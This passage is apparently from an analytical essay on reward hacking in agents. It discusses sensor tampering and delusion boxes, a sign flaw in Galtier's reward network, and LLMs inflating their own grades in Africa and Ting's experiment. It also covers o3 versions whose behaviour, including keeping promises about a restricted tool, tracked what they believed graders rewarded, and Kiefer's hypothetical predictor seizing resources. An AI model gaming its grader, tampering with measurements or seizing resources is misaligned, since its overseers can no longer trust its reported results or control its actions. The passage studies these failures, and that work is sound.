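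The two errors give the agent no reason to prefer one solution over the other, so it may keep whichever it finds first. Adding a penalty for effort, usually a sensible precaution, makes the agent choose the button if pressing it takes less effort than turning the dial.

This also meets the formal definition. Turning the dial slightly too low, to 1.9, leaves both the reading and the room 0.2 units from the target. Pressing the button brings the reading exactly to the target but leaves the room 4 units away.

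In the lamp's earlier failures, either the prediction error or the motor error was large enough to expose the problem. With the sensor covered, someone has to check something else, such as a second sensor or the electricity meter. Raising the target to 6 would also expose this button, which can only produce a reading of 4, so the agent would have to go back to the dial. It would not expose a delusion box, which could report 6.

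The table extends this comparison to the other failures.

| Failure | What is optimised | What goes wrong | What would reveal it | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-room behaviour | Low surprise or low prediction error | The agent settles where input is easy to predict | Comparing the input with a separate target | A target or preferences that experience can't change |
| Self-agreement | Confidence, or agreement among answers | A common wrong answer displaces the right one | Problems with known answers | A reward that depends on outside checks |
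| Exploiting a world model | Predicted distance from the target | The search finds actions whose effects the model gets wrong | Carrying out the plan | Fresh data, shorter searches, penalties for uncertainty |
| Self-confirming behaviour | Any goal, given a false belief | The agent never tries the action that would correct the belief | Trying that action | Exploration |
| Harmful self-fulfilling prediction | Accuracy, sometimes including the forecast's own influence | The forecast helps cause a bad outcome | Withholding the forecast from a random group | Separate forecasts for each decision, no credit for influence |
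| Misspecified reward | An accurate but incomplete measure | Whatever the measure omits gets worse | Measuring what it omits | A better reward |
| Sensor tampering | A sensor reading | The reading no longer reflects the outcome | A second sensor the agent can't reach | Keeping the agent away from the measurement |

A fix for one failure may not fix another. Exploration would help an agent that had never touched the dial, but it could also lead the agent to the button. With fresh data, the agent would learn more accurately how the button affects the reading and could then use the button more reliably.

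### A version of Galtier's network that seeks reward

To make his network pursue rewards, Galtier suggests giving the input neuron that signals reward a target of zero, then training the actions to maximise the squared motor error instead of minimising it. With a target of zero, this means maximising

Σ (0 − p)² = Σ p²

where *p* is the predicted reward. Galtier intends this to increase current and future rewards, but squaring removes the sign. A prediction of −4 scores 16, while a prediction of 3 scores only 9, so large negative predictions satisfy the formula as well as large positive ones do.

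The simplified learning rule that Galtier gives for this case has the same flaw:

new M = M + ε p(t) r(t − 1)

M contains the weights that produce the action, r(t − 1) is the reservoir's previous activity, and ε is the step size. The update is proportional to the predicted reward, so its direction depends on that prediction's sign. Suppose there is one weight, the reservoir activity stays at 1, each unit of action raises the predicted reward by 1, and ε is 0.1. If the predicted reward starts at 0.5, it rises to 0.55 and then 0.605. If it starts at −0.5, it falls to −0.55 and then −0.605. If it starts at zero, the actions don't change. The rule also treats the effect of an action on the prediction as part of the constant ε, which works only while that effect keeps the same sign.

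The reward neuron has zero activity when there is no reward, so its activity should never be negative, and perceptive learning in the other half of the network will correct any prediction that is. The flaw therefore matters most early in training, before the predictions are accurate. It would also matter if a designer used negative activity to represent punishment, because the network would then favour a punishment of 4 over a reward of 3. Maximising the predicted reward rather than its square would fix the sign problem.

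Even with this correction, the network would have a stronger incentive to tamper than the original. For a controller with a target of 4, a button that produces a reading of 4 is only as good as turning on the lamp, and a button that produces a reading of 100 is useless. A controller that maximises the reading would choose the second button over any action that doesn't tamper with the reading. Galtier did not test the reward version in simulation.

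### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested whether language models would learn to inflate their own grades. They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three kinds of reward:

- In the control condition, an outside score determined the reward.
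- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- In the self-grading condition, the model's grade was its reward.

On summaries, Llama soon gave itself grades of about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, its accuracy was about 0.20. (For summaries, accuracy means how closely the wording overlapped with a reference summary.)

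Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 in the self-grading condition and about 0.55 when the grade had no effect on the reward, so more than half of the inflation occurred without any incentive. For film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 with self-grading and close to zero or negative without it. Mistral got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to do the task and tamper at the same time.

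They also prove that tampering is the best policy under simple assumptions. If an action that always gives the maximum reward of 1 is always available, and honest work gives at most 0.8 on average, then choosing honest work at any step lowers the expected total reward by at least 0.2, however much the agent values the future. The proof describes an ideal learner, so the experiment was needed to test whether ordinary training would find this policy.

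The experiment is small, and giving a high grade is about the easiest form of tampering possible. As expected, summaries did not improve in the self-grading condition, since nothing in it rewarded good answers. But comparing the conditions isolates the cause well, because the models in the last two conditions followed the same instructions and differed only in whether the grade counted.

Neither self-grading nor majority voting measures whether an answer is good, but self-grading is easier to exploit. A model that grades itself can raise its grade without changing its answer, whereas a model rewarded for agreement has to change how often it gives each answer.

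### Models that act on what they think a grader wants

The failures so far can all occur in an agent that has no beliefs about how it is being judged. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies models that may have such beliefs, and calls a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In one example, a version of a model from late in training answered 4 when it was asked for a random odd number and also shown a stray note describing a grader that rewarded even numbers.

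To measure this tendency, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The documents for one copy described graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a repeated calculation in Python, and users or developers who prefer ordinary loops. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. The researchers then compared how often the copies used comprehensions:

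grader gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when the other party prefers them

If the first copy used them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that followed its users' preferences would have a negative gap. Setting the grader's preferences against another party's matters because a model given only the grader's preferences might infer that users share them.

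They applied the test to several versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed fairly flat. The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded had a much larger effect on whether it kept such promises in the late version than in the early one.

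To check the method, they measured the gap in two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. The gap was 86 points for the one based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. It rose far less for the one based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned to hack less thoroughly.

Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model might have learned to skip difficult tests whenever it sees them, without considering how anyone will grade the result. Another might think constantly about its grader and behave well because it expects to be rewarded, but this good behaviour might not last if it believed nobody was grading it. Agents that minimise surprise or match a target can fail without representing a grader at all, so a test for reward-seeking would miss their failures.

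### Kiefer's argument about motivation

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that digital agents' lack of any motivation of their own is a deeper cause of reward hacking than badly chosen rewards. One of his examples is a form of dark-room behaviour. A powerful text predictor whose inputs depend on its earlier outputs might, in theory, seize resources to ensure it receives only predictable inputs.

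He starts by observing that an agent built to maximise an encoded reward has no reason not to raise it in any way it can find, and a more capable agent will find more ways. The agent also can't outgrow its reward, because it can't act against its own program and would judge any proposed change to its goals by the goals it already has.

Kiefer says that living things can revise what controls them. People change their habits, and even innate fears can change lastingly. He attributes this to a tendency in living things to increase entropy, or variety, within limits set by their bodies. Random physical fluctuations are part of how a brain thinks, but a digital computer has to suppress them so that its program runs exactly. Kiefer concludes that an agent simulated on a digital computer has no internal source of motivation. Wen (2025), in *The Missing Reward*, is more hopeful about software and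 proposes active inference as a basis for agents that learn from experience without continuous human reward. In Kiefer's view, running active inference on a digital computer would not be enough to give an agent motivation of its own.

One of the measures Kiefer uses to illustrate his view does discourage dark-room behaviour. Empowerment is the amount of information that an agent's actions carry about what happens next:

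empowerment = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the entropy of the resulting states, and H(S | A) is the entropy that remains once the action is known. A dark room where nothing ever changes gives 0 bits, and so does a television showing four patterns at random, because the agent's actions don't affect the pattern. A hallway from which the agent can reliably reach any of four rooms gives 2 bits. But if the agent measures states by its observations, a delusion box that can display any of 1,024 pictures on command gives 10 bits. An agent that maximised empowerment measured this way would avoid the dark room but tamper with its sensors.

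Addiction is an obvious problem for Kiefer's account, since people have motivation of their own and still pursue chemical rewards at the expense of their health. He replies that addiction is a pathology in people, whereas a pure reward-maximiser has no reason to do anything else. That may explain why people sometimes resist, but it implies that endogenous motivation doesn't prevent reward hacking. The essay *irrationality as a defense mechanism for reward hacking* goes further and treats such behaviour as the human default, so the question is why people don't reward-hack themselves to death.

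The essay suggests that conflicting preferences make it harder for people to satisfy any one preference by fooling themselves. In its example, Alice wants to feel successful and therefore applies only to a university that is sure to accept her. If she also wants a friend to think she is successful, guilt may push her to apply to a better one. This proposal is speculative, but if it is right, a programmer could protect a digital agent in the same way.

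Kiefer regards the fixed program as the real source of the problem in software, but he considers whether better goals would solve it. Human infants also manipulate their surroundings to satisfy simple desires, so perhaps artificial agents just need more complex goals, or goals that keep certain quantities within healthy limits. He grants that such goals are more stable than pursuing unlimited reward, and that goals spread across many local calculations would be at least slightly harder to hack.

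Flexible goals don't protect an agent either. Sajid and colleagues' agent revised its preferences as it gained experience and came to prefer the hole. Kiefer's theory also doesn't explain why Africa and Ting's models inflated their grades more when the grades determined their reward, since the models were equally digital in every condition. The difference in incentives explains the result without appealing to life or entropy.

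Kiefer acknowledges that his kind of alignment would guarantee little. On his account, plankton are "deeply aligned with human beings" because they too have motivation of their own, and agreement on particular goals requires much more. The owner of the bedroom machine has a particular goal: a room at 21 degrees. A machine that could revise its own goals might stop trying to control its thermometer reading, but it might also stop trying to control the room's temperature.
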